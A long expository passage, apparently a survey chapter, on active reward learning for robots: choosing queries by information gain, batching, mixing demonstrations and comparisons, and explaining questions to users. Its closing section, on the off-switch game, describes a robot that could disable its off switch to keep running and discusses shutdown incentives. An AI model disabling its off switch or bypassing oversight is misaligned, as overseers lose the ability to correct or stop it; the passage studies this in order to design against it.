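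Suppose the user has one of two goals, which the robot thinks are equally likely. The robot can ask query A or query B, each of which shows one trajectory on the left and one on the right.

| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user picks "left" under goal 1 | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that the user picks "left" under goal 2 | 50% | 5% |
| Robot's prediction for "left" | 50% | 50% |
| Volume removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
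| Robot's uncertainty about the answer, H(q) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's own uncertainty, E[H(q \| θ)] | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Under both goals, the person is equally likely to give either answer to Query A, so the answer carries no information about which goal they have. The answer to Query B nearly identifies the goal. Volume removal depends only on the robot's prediction, which is 50% for both queries, so it scores them equally. Information gain takes the robot's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the person's, which for B is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or 0.29 bits.

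Volume removal can even rank queries in the wrong order, as the choice between the direct route and the detour in the kitchen shows. A cautious user picks the detour 95% of the time and a hurried one 27% of the time, so the robot gives the detour a probability of 61%. This query's volume removal score is 0.48, lower than that of the worthless query A. Its information gain is 0.41 bits, less than query B's because the hurried user only slightly prefers the direct route and will often pick the detour.

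For linear rewards, the pairs that score well also have a geometric description. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) shows that the robot's uncertainty is greatest when both trajectories earn the same reward under its current best estimate of θ, and that the person's uncertainty is smallest when the trajectories' features are as far apart as possible. For most other values of θ, one of two such trajectories is clearly better, so most users will find the choice easy.

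### What the greedy choice costs

Information gain has diminishing returns on average, a property called submodularity. Suppose the robot has several different queries with the same answer probabilities as query B. The first gives 0.71 bits. Whatever the answer, the robot is then 95% sure of one goal, so the second query gives only 0.17 bits on average, and the third gives 0.08.

This property would give a guarantee if the robot had to fix its whole list of questions before hearing any answers. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that when returns diminish and never turn negative, picking items greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of what the best list of the same length achieves. The 2019 paper used this theorem to claim that a robot choosing by information gain gets within a fraction ε of the best sequence if it asks log(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, it would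 need three times as many to reach 95% of the best possible information.

But a robot in the query loop picks each question after hearing the previous answers, so diminishing returns have to hold after every possible sequence of answers, not just on average. This stronger property is called adaptive submodularity. The example above violates it because the second answer contradicts the first about one time in ten. The robot is then back at even odds, and the next question is worth 0.71 bits again, far more than the 0.17 bits expected from the second. Bıyık and colleagues accordingly say in their later journal article that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular, and comes with no theoretical guarantee.

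Sadigh and colleagues proved a guarantee for volume removal in the adaptive case. But it concerns the volume removed before rescaling, and a robot can remove a lot of this volume by asking about identical trajectories. The journal article concedes that the result gives little indication of how much the robot learns. The case for information gain therefore has to be based on experiments.

### The 2019 experiments

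Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two scores in simulation. They used an abstract linear system, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a target past an obstacle. In each domain they drew 100 sets of reward parameters at random and had a program answer the queries according to the noisily rational model. They measured learning by the average cosine of the angle between the true θ and the robot's sampled values, which is 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true θ.

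The robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four domains. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions, where a wrong answer can slow all the learning that follows.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a third answer, "About Equal". This helped volume removal a great deal, since two identical trajectories were no longer its best query, but information gain still performed better. One reason may be that the identical pair still scores 0.64 with the researchers' settings, when no query with three possible answers can score above 0.67.

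The studies with people matter more than the simulations, because a simulated user who answers exactly as the robot's model predicts makes for a very favourable test. Fifteen people did the driving and tossing tasks on a screen, and 12 worked with a physical Fetch robot. They first ranked the features, described in plain language, to help them answer consistently. Each participant then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After every question they rated how easy the choice had been on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

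People found the information gain questions easier than the volume removal questions in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs of trajectories that they couldn't tell apart, and information gain produced significantly fewer in the driving and tossing tasks. At the end of those two tasks, participants also compared the best trajectories under the rewards each method had learned, and they preferred the trajectory from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison for the Fetch robot because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long.

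The studies are small, but they measured what the theory predicts, and the participants did not know which method chose their questions. No participant answered randomly chosen questions, so the studies don't show how information gain compares with random selection. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Much of its advantage in ease over volume removal may therefore come from how hard volume removal's questions are.

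No later criterion has replaced information gain. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, still call it the state of the art for rewards with few parameters. Other researchers have extended it, for instance by subtracting a penalty for each question, which gives the robot a rule for when to stop asking. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, keep the criterion and correct the robot's initial belief.

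### Differences that don't change behaviour

Information gain counts any expected reduction in uncertainty about θ, even if it has no effect on what the robot does. Suppose the robot knows that its user is in a hurry but not how much of a hurry, so the weights on speed and distance could be (3, 1) or (5, 1). The direct route beats the detour by 10 to 9 under the first weights and by 16 to 13 under the second, so the robot will take the direct route either way. Asking the user to compare the two routes still has an information gain of 0.07 bits, because a more hurried user would answer more reliably. A pair of trajectories that better distinguished the two possible users would have a higher information gain. If the robot will only ever choose between these two routes, all such questions waste the user's time.

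Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a way to avoid this in 2020. The robot looks for two candidates, θ₁ and θ₂, that are both plausible and would make each other unhappy. Let ξ₁ be the best trajectory under θ₁ and ξ₂ the best under θ₂. The robot picks the two candidates that maximise

P(θ₁) P(θ₂) × [R₁(ξ₁) − R₁(ξ₂) + R₂(ξ₂) − R₂(ξ₁)]

and asks the user to choose between ξ₁ and ξ₂. The bracket adds up the regret on both sides, meaning what a user with θ₁ would lose if the robot acted on θ₂, and the reverse. For the hurried and the cautious user at even odds, the regrets are 1 and 3, and the score is ¼ × 4 = 1. For the two hurried users it is 0, since both want the same route.

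This works better than information gain when the aim is to find the best trajectory, but the robot must compute the best trajectory for many values of θ before each question. In the 2019 study, this calculation was too demanding to run even once per participant on the Fetch robot.

In 2024, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, offered a more general method. The designer supplies a function f that measures how well two reward functions agree in whatever respect matters for the job. The robot then prefers the query after which its remaining candidates agree best with one another:

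score(Q) = Σ P(q) × E[f(R_θ, R_θ′)]

The average is over pairs of candidates, θ and θ′, from the belief after the answer q. If the remaining candidates all behave alike, further questions gain nothing under this score, even if the robot still doesn't know the exact weights. Sampling from a new belief for every possible answer would be slow, so Ellis and colleagues rewrite the formula to let the robot compute it from samples of its current belief, without a planner. Information gain is the special case in which f is the log-probability of θ.

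They tried three versions of f. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to comparison queries, and the second checks whether they rank trajectories the same way. The third is EPIC, a published distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy.

In all three of their experiments, a robot or program asks questions in one setting and uses what it learns in another. In a synthetic test with 15 features, ten of the features follow a different distribution in the second setting. In a simulated feeding task, the robot learns where a patient wants the spoon from queries about one model of arm, and the learned reward then has to work for another model. In a language task, the program learns writing preferences from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions and applies them to a philosophy forum. The new criteria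 beat information gain in every case, by up to 85%.

These margins probably overstate what a designer would gain in an ordinary task. Information gain ignores the setting in which the robot will act, whereas the designer can build that setting into f, so we would expect information gain to do worst when the setting changes. Ellis and colleagues also scored the methods on the same measures of agreement that the new criteria target, and all the answers came from programs rather than people. The underlying criticism of information gain is still sound, and the grid experiment with instructive demonstrations also supported it.

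### Several questions at once

After answering a question, a participant must wait while the robot computes the next one. In one user study in the journal article, which used volume removal, each query took about 45 seconds to generate, and several people complained. One remedy is to prepare a batch of queries between updates. One person can then answer them without a break, or several people can share them.

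A good batch of queries has to be varied as well as informative, because the ten queries with the highest scores are likely to be near-copies of one another. Two queries like B about the same pair of goals are worth 0.71 + 0.17 = 0.88 bits together. They would be worth 1.43 bits if the second concerned a separate matter that the robot was equally unsure about.

Bıyık's thesis covers several methods for choosing a batch of queries, including one that uses determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour sets whose members differ from each other. The robot could also build the batch greedily, each time adding the query that most increases the joint information gain of the batch. Since it receives no answers while building the batch, the 63% guarantee would apply to that batch. But ten queries have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so calculating the gain exactly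 soon becomes too slow.

Asking questions in batches makes each answer less useful because the robot chooses the questions before hearing any of the answers. The first nine answers may make the tenth question pointless, for example. Batching is still worthwhile if the person loses patience faster from waiting for questions than from answering them.

### Where the candidates come from

Scoring can only identify the best query among the available candidates. *CRED* (2026), which still selects queries by information gain, describes generating good trajectory pairs as a major challenge. Random movements, like those used for the 500,000 queries in 2019, seldom resemble what a competent robot would do.

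An earlier paper on the same method, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), has the robot work out what it would do if each of several sampled rewards were the true one, and build its queries from the results. The method also varies the environment, so that trajectories that would look alike in one place look different in another. With ten simulated users, it produced more informative questions over the first ten rounds and faster learning than the alternatives.

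The error in the learned reward was 84% lower than with the best alternative on a grid and 97% lower on street maps, but the resulting policy was only 5 and 1 percentage points more accurate, respectively. Most of the extra precision evidently made little difference to where the robot went, which is the waste that Ellis and colleagues object to.

The robot can also construct its queries instead of picking them from a list. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) tests this on the task of tuning the controller that keeps a wheeled robot on a path. Constructed queries gave the best results in all the experiments. Picking the most informative query from a random sample came close in some of them and consistently beat asking random queries.

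The loop needs samples from the belief, and these are harder to get when a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features. Describing even a simple bell-shaped belief over a million network parameters means recording how each parameter varies with every other, which takes a trillion numbers. Many researchers instead train several networks separately and treat them as the sample.

Zhou and Biyik restrict the belief to a small number of directions in which the network's parameters can vary. With 100 directions, for example, the table shrinks to 10,000 numbers. They update this belief after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking hidden quantities, and can draw as many sample networks from it as they like. On standard collections of recorded movements, their method needed no more answers than four established ways of representing a network's uncertainty,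 and it ran much faster.

### When random questions do as well

Language models also learn from comparisons. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training makes responses like it more likely. Active selection looks attractive because developers may collect hundreds of thousands of judgements. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward function, and collected comparisons of new responses from each model as it changed. Other AI models served as judges.

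Active selection did not consistently beat picking pairs at random. With one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, it made no significant difference under one judge and did worse under two others. It also made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. The models were no better at the same number of labels, so active selection did not reduce the number of labels needed, which might have justified the extra computing time for a developer who pays people for their judgements.

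Oh and colleagues suspect that the model's own responses are already such good training material that almost any pair will do. Lopes and colleagues found no benefit from choosing questions on the grid of unrelated rewards, where every question was about equally poor. In both cases the questions hardly differed in value, and a robot gains from choosing only when some are much better than others.

Oh and colleagues tested a different rule from information gain, so their language model result doesn't count directly against it. Their method picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, then picks the two responses to each prompt that the model itself rates furthest apart. Unless it doubted its own ratings, a robot that maximised information gain would avoid such a pair because it could already predict the answer. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit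 Reward Gap* (2025) instead keeps the pairs that the model rates closest together. However, it selects from comparisons that already have labels, so it can reduce the amount of training but not the number of questions that anyone has to answer.

Active selection did help one model in the tests by Oh and colleagues. When they trained Gemma-2B on randomly chosen pairs to be harmless, some runs collapsed, and its average score on general ability tests fell by 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. With active selection, the score hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models, and the added stability never made the judges prefer the model's responses by a meaningful margin.

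## Choosing the form of the question and explaining it to the person

Besides asking its user to compare two routes, the cup robot could ask for a demonstration, show one route and ask what was wrong with it, or ask whether it should keep away from people. These questions differ in how much the robot learns from an answer and how much work the person has to do. They also affect what the person believes about the robot, which in turn affects how well the person answers and how long they keep answering.

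### Every answer as a choice

To learn from an answer, the robot needs a model of how the person arrived at it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one formula for nearly all forms of question. They treat every answer as a choice from a set of options, C, and assume that the person chooses in the noisily rational way. Since a reward function scores trajectories and can't score a sentence or a button press, they also need a translation, ψ, from each option to robot behaviour:

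P(person picks c | θ) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all the options c′ in C. If an option stands for several trajectories, R(ψ(c)) is their average reward. When the options are two trajectories, this is the usual formula for comparisons.

| Form | What the person can choose from | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
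| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Critique that picks out the best part | Every segment of a given length | That segment |
| Approval or disapproval | "Good" or "bad" | The trajectory on show, or the one the person had expected |
| Instruction in words | Everything the person might have said | The trajectories that fit the words |
| Choice of reward function | The reward functions on offer | What the robot does under that function in the training environments |

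Some of these translations are less straightforward than they look. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. A user who says "bad" after a decent trip across the kitchen may only mean that yesterday's trip was better. The meaning of an instruction also depends on what the person could have said instead. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so.

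The robot knows the options in a comparison because it produced them, but in a demonstration it has to guess what else the person could have done. If the user steers the arm around the table only because the arm's joints are hard to control, a robot that assumes the direct route was available will conclude that the user is cautious. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which applies whenever the robot doesn't know what options the person had.

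The formula also covers behaviour that the robot never asked for. If the user switches the robot off halfway across the kitchen, the robot can infer that stopping there was better than finishing the trip. The choice of the off switch is also evidence, because the user could have nudged the arm instead. All these signals update the same belief, so the robot can combine them and can compare forms of question by their information gain before asking.

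### What an answer tells the robot and what it costs

A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits. A comparison between two options therefore carries at most one bit, which Bıyık and colleagues see as the main weakness of comparisons. A demonstration chosen from 1,000 different routes could carry up to about 10 bits, but it will usually carry far fewer because people make mistakes and many values of θ lead to the same best route.

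Adding a third answer to a comparison raises the limit to 1.58 bits at almost no cost. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, let people reply "I don't know". In their model, each trajectory competes with the other under a handicap of 1 unit of reward, and the person is more likely to reply "I don't know" when the rewards are close. For the direct route and the detour, the model predicts these answers:

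| Answer | Hurried user | Cautious user |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 50% | 2% |
| Detour | 12% | 88% |
| I don't know | 38% | 10% |

Adding "I don't know" as a third answer raises the information gain from 0.41 to 0.50 bits. The answer is useful evidence because the hurried user finds this choice harder. A robot that started at even odds would be 79% sure after hearing it that the user is hurried. That conclusion would be wrong if the user simply hadn't been watching, so the extra information depends on people using the third answer as the model assumes.

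Comparisons require little physical effort, but someone has to watch both trajectories, and one of them may be bad. *Asking Smarter Questions* explains that carrying out arbitrary trajectories on a real robot is unsafe, but that a robot that filters out the unsafe ones shows only acceptable behaviour, and a reward function learned from such examples tends to overrate behaviour that people would reject. For this reason, Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated trajectories.

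A critique needs only one trajectory, and the answer can show where the fault is. Cui and Niekum's method, for example, asks for critiques of trajectories the robot generates. If the cup robot divides its trip into ten segments and the user picks the worst, the answer can give the robot up to 3.3 bits of information. It may also suggest the reason, for instance if the worst segment passes behind the occupied chair. But unlike a demonstration, it doesn't show what the user would have accepted instead.

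The robot can also ask about a feature directly. In 2012, Cakmak and Thomaz sorted a robot's possible questions into requests for labels, requests for demonstrations and questions about features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, credit them with describing how naturally people answer each kind. If the user says distance from people doesn't matter, the robot can immediately set the weight on distance close to zero, which would otherwise take many comparisons. If the user says it does matter, the robot still has to find out how much speed they would give up for it. One solution is to add feature questions to comparisons, as Basu, Singhal and Dragan did in 2018 so that people could explain their choices.

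Choices among reward functions are meant for designers more than for users. A designer typically writes a reward function, tries it in a few training environments and adjusts it until the robot behaves well there. Inverse reward design treats the resulting function as evidence about what the designer wants, and relies on it only in environments like those. If the designer of the cup robot tests it only in an empty kitchen, the function they settle on gives no evidence about how much weight to put on distance from people. A robot that takes this into account will still be uncertain about that weight when it first meets someone in a chair, and can act cautiously.

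In active inverse reward design, which Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2018, the robot offers the designer several reward functions and asks which is best. It chooses the set so that the answer will be informative. The designer can judge the functions by the behaviour they produce, without knowing the right weights. The drawback is the computation required, since the robot has to plan under every function it might offer.

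### Why demonstrations tend to come first

Bıyık and colleagues developed DemPref, a method that starts with demonstrations and then switches to comparisons. They describe demonstrations as informative but imprecise, since a demonstration may leave out some aspects of the task, whereas comparisons can isolate the aspect the robot is unsure about.

They also present a theorem that this order is the most efficient. The intuition is that the demonstrations are the same whenever they arrive, but the robot chooses each comparison using its current belief, so it can choose better comparisons if it already has the demonstrations. A robot that plans its questions perfectly can't do worse by having the demonstrations early, because it could always ignore them and ask what it would have asked without them.

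Jeon and colleagues ran a simulation in which the program could ask for demonstrations and comparisons in any order. For each of its ten questions, it chose the type that would leave fewer candidate reward functions. The simulation used eight grids of 25 × 25 coloured squares, where the reward was a weighted sum of red, green and blue. The program asked its questions on four of the grids, and the researchers measured regret on the other four. Averaged over 50 true rewards, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons were better later.

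Programs that learned from demonstrations alone improved quickly at first and then stalled, while those that learned from comparisons alone got further but took longer. Programs that combined the two reached lower regret than with demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than with comparisons alone.

The stall is expected because a demonstrator who never errs reveals only which route is best. Once every remaining candidate gives the same best route in each training grid, another demonstration adds no information. A comparison can still show which of two inferior routes is worse, which may matter on a new map.

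The simulation favored demonstrations because the simulated person never erred and a demonstration counted as no more work than a comparison. The selection rule also favored them slightly, since it judged demonstrations by the average number of candidates they would leave and comparisons by the worst case. If a demonstration takes a real person as long as five comparisons, the robot should weigh its information gain against the up to five bits those comparisons could provide. Jeon and colleagues note that such differences in effort are easy to include alongside the information gain. Still, their result agrees with the order that other researchers had chosen by hand, including Ibarz and colleagues for Atari games in 2018 and Palan and colleagues for robots in 2019.

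The paper also works through a case in which a robot arm has to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. A designer first supplies equal weights, which produce good movements in two training scenes. Many of the 1,371 candidate weightings fit this evidence, but some of them bring the arm too close to the person in two new scenes. Next, the robot shows an inefficient movement that stays too near the table, and the person improves it. After a third answer, this time to a comparison, every remaining candidate gives the right movement in all four scenes. Because all the answers are perfect, the example illustrates how the forms can complement each other but doesn't show how often three answers would be enough.

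### What people conclude from the robot's questions

Habibian and colleagues describe a robot arm learning to put away dishes. It already knows it should stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. To get a clear answer about height, it might show one low movement that stacks the dishes and one high movement that leaves them unstacked. The question is informative, but it misleads the user, who will probably think the robot doesn't know where the dishes go.

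The researchers propose a simple model of how people interpret such questions. If a feature is the same in both trajectories, people assume that the robot has settled it, and if it differs, they assume that the robot is unsure. To make this precise, let z* be the list of means and standard deviations of the features over the trajectories that the robot would choose under its current belief. A feature that the robot has settled has a standard deviation near zero. Let μ_Q and σ_Q be the means and standard deviations over the trajectories in question Q. A person who thinks that the robot's knowledge is z expects question Q with probability

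P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

The person uses the last few questions to form their own belief about z. The robot can therefore choose questions by a combined score:

score(Q) = information gain + λ × (probability that the person gives to z*)

The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood. If it gives weight to nothing else, it may learn nothing. For example, it could show one movement that starts low and ends high and another that does the reverse. The user would see that the robot is unsure about height, but both movements have the same average height, so the user's answer wouldn't help the robot. A good compromise is to show one movement that stays low throughout and one that starts high before coming down to stack the dishes.

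In an online survey, fifty people correctly identified from the questions alone which one or two of three features the robot was unsure about. Fifty others compared questions that varied both uncertain features at once with questions that varied one at a time, and there was no significant difference in how well they understood them (p = 0.66). People had only three features to keep track of, so this may not hold for more complicated tasks.

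In simulations with 100 users who interpreted questions exactly as the model predicts, the robot learned as fast with the combined score as with information gain alone. The simulated users learned no more about the robot's learning from questions chosen only for information gain than from random questions.

Ten people taught a Fetch robot arm three tasks in person, answering eight questions per task under each method. They found the combined questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on particular parts of the task (p < 0.01 for each). Their judgements of how well the final behaviour matched their wishes did not differ significantly between methods, though a study of ten people could easily miss a small difference.

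Another study, with ten new participants, tested what people could do with this understanding. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions, people who had seen the combined questions recognised that the robot had learned everything except this. Those who had seen the purely informative questions were unsure about every part of the task. In a stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six of the combined questions, but answered all twelve of the informative ones and never felt ready to stop.

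This is a substantial reduction, but late in the process the robot's questions mainly show the user what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues prove that, if the user answers consistently, the information gain falls towards zero and the questions come to serve only that purpose. By then, the robot could perhaps just show the user the trajectory it plans to follow.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* tests this alternative for a different purpose. Twelve people gave corrective demonstrations to a real Franka arm carrying a mug. In one condition, the robot first carried out its current plan, and participants often misidentified the feature it hadn't learned. In another condition, the robot named the feature, and participants overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it. A single movement shows people what the robot will do, but they may not know which part of it the robot is unsure about.

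### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

A person guiding a robot arm can't attend to everything at once. In an example from Merker and colleagues, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes stays farther away. The robot can't determine from these demonstrations whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person was busy with other things. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the laptop doesn't matter.

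The researchers use the variation between demonstrations to find features that may need attention. If the person was controlling a feature, its value should be similar in every demonstration. What counts as similar depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature varies when it is attended to and when it is ignored. The robot then works out which set of neglected features best explains the variation it sees. Irrelevant features, such as the cup's distance from apples and forks on the table, also vary, so a language model, GPT-5.2, first removes the features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task.

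In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), the robot names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations. It then treats the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature and the original ones mainly as evidence about the other features. In the study with the Franka arm, each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions. The robot either named the feature, carried out its current plan, or only asked for more demonstrations.

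Naming the feature improved the learned behaviour by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set. Behaviour got worse by 0.016 when the robot showed its plan instead, and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance. These differences were significant, but they depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it gave the old and new demonstrations equal weight, behaviour got worse by 0.017 even after it had named the feature. When the researchers applied the unequal weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore comes from letting the robot interpret the demonstrations better. Naming the feature is still useful, because otherwise the robot has no grounds for assuming that the person concentrated on it.

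The explanation didn't significantly reduce the participants' workload. They still had to guide the same arm along similar paths. People didn't clearly prefer it either. Five chose it as their favourite, five chose seeing the robot's plan, and two chose no guidance. One person who liked seeing the plan said they only had to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory".

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues keep this way of detecting neglected features but have the robot ask comparison queries about them. They object to asking for more demonstrations because that puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to show these features.

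Following the demonstrations with comparisons, as DemPref does, can leave the robot with a false belief that the comparisons correct only slowly. Suppose the kitchen user is cautious but paid no attention to distance while demonstrating, so the robot is 90% sure that they are hurried. When the user picks the detour over the direct route, the probability that they are cautious rises from 10% to only 28%. If they give the same kind of answer to a second question with the same answer probabilities, it rises to 58%. Had the robot started from even odds, the same two answers would have raised the probability to 78% and then 93%. The false belief also makes the robot less likely to ask the question, because its expected information gain falls from 0.41 to 0.14 bits.

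Merker and colleagues therefore correct the belief before the robot asks anything. They approximate it with a bell-shaped distribution over the weights and treat three groups of features differently:

- For well-taught features, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For poorly taught features, it discards what it learned and makes the belief flat, so that only the comparisons can determine these weights.
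- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the belief near zero. The concentration is stronger the more often the language model calls the feature irrelevant when asked ten times.

The selection rule is still information gain. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, the most informative questions are now usually about them.

The robot also tells the person what to look at: "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop. Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." It then interprets the answer as if the person had ignored everything else. In the choice model, each feature has its own reliability parameter β, which is zero for every feature the robot didn't name. If two trajectories have the same value for the named feature, a question comparing them has no information gain, so the robot won't ask it.

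The simulations used a robot arm carrying either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, and there were 20 combinations of neglected features across the two scenes. The researchers compared starting from their corrected belief with the standard method, which starts from the uncorrected belief. Both methods select questions by information gain.

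Averaged over the 20 combinations, the corrected belief improved behaviour by 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Suppressing only the irrelevant features gave part of the benefit, so discarding the misleading evidence about the neglected features seems to account for much of the rest. The bell-shaped approximation on its own did worse than the standard method.

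Explanations were less successful in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, the robot that gave explanations improved quickly and then got worse. It was learning that distance to the person mattered but not how to trade it off against keeping the cup upright, because the simulated person had stopped considering the cup. Since the method limits the overall size of the weights, increasing the weight on distance reduced the others.

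Twelve people then took part in a study with the coffee scene. The robot started with either the standard or the corrected belief, and either gave an explanation or didn't. Every participant experienced all four combinations and answered 10 questions for each of two tasks per combination. The corrected belief and the explanation each improved the learned behaviour significantly (p < 0.001), and each helped more when combined with the other. On their own, they worked about equally well.

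Explanations helped people more than they helped the simulated users, possibly because they can correct a problem that the simulation left out. A simulated user without an explanation weighs every feature correctly, while a real person comparing two moving arms probably doesn't. Ten questions may also be too few for the later decline to show up.

Participants found questions with an explanation easier to answer and understood their purpose better. They did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113). Explanations also lowered their workload, but had no significant effect on how they ranked the four combinations (p = 0.231):

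| Starting belief | Explanation | Workload, 0 to 100 | Average rank, 1 = best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The rankings lean towards explanations, and with twelve participants the test would miss a moderate preference, but the comments suggest that opinions really were divided. Some participants were glad to know what to focus on, while one wasn't sure how much priority to give it and another "liked balancing" the features themselves. A robot could widen its instructions as it learns, which might suit these people better and would also address the decline in the simulations. Merker and colleagues leave this for later work.

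To test whether comparisons are less work than demonstrations, they compared the workload ratings from their explanation conditions with those from the May study. Physical demand was far lower for comparisons (3.8, versus 31.7 for demonstrations). Overall workload was 17.4 versus 24.2, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.205). Without physical demand, the scores were closer still, at 20.1 and 22.7. The ratings came from two separate groups of twelve people, so this is weak evidence either way. It supports choosing comparisons when moving the arm is hard for the user, but not the claim that they take less effort overall.

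The October study also made the robot's job easier than it would be in a home. A program supplied the original demonstrations. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of the features and told participants which four objectives to pursue, so participants weren't teaching the robot their own wishes. In the simulations, where the robot had to sort the features itself, it sometimes classed a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discarded good evidence and behaved worse until the comparisons had replaced that evidence. With a real user, the same mistake would also produce an explanation that points them to the wrong feature. Neither study tested how people respond to such an explanation.

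## Deciding whether to ask, act or stop

Even a well-worded question interrupts someone, so a robot that asks about everything is a nuisance. But if it never asks, it will eventually do damage that a single question would have prevented. It therefore has to compare asking with its other options at that moment.

### What permission is worth

The simplest question is "Shall I do this?" Suppose the cup robot arrives with the tea and finds the table covered in papers. It could sweep them into a drawer to make room. It assigns a 60% chance that the user would be glad, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that the papers are in a careful order, in which case moving them is worth −20. Leaving them alone is worth 0.

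Clearing the table: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Asking someone who knows: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is to leave the papers where they are. Asking lets it gain the 10 when the answer is yes and avoid the loss when the answer is no.

People give wrong answers, though. If the user errs with probability e, whichever answer is right, and the robot obeys, asking is worth

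0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

At an error rate of 10% this comes to 4.6. It falls to 0 at an error rate of 3/7, or about 43%, and above that the robot should leave the papers alone without asking.

The robot's own confidence matters as much as the user's reliability. Here is the same choice for robots that hold different beliefs about the papers:

| Robot's probability that the user would be glad | Value of clearing the table | Value of asking someone who never errs | Gain over the best option without asking | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
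|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −11 | 3 | 3 | 18% |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Asking helps most when the robot is unsure whether to act or do nothing. When it is almost certain which is better, a good answer can help only a little, but a bad one can do a lot of harm.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of choice to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass oversight, for instance by disabling its off switch, and carry out an action whose value to the human is U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can ask permission by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

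The old worry behind the game is that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody programmed it to value survival. As Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove this reason by adding a correction to the robot's utility function, but the best they could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

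In the off-switch game the robot's goal is to maximise U for the human, and it doesn't know U. If the human lets the action proceed exactly when U is positive, the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The left-hand term is what the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the right-hand term is the harm it would risk by going ahead. For the papers they are 6 and 8, so waiting gains 6. Neither term can be negative, so a robot facing such a human never has a reason to disable the switch. If it considers both a good and a bad outcome possible, it strictly prefers to wait, even when it is 99% sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard value-of-information theorem that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

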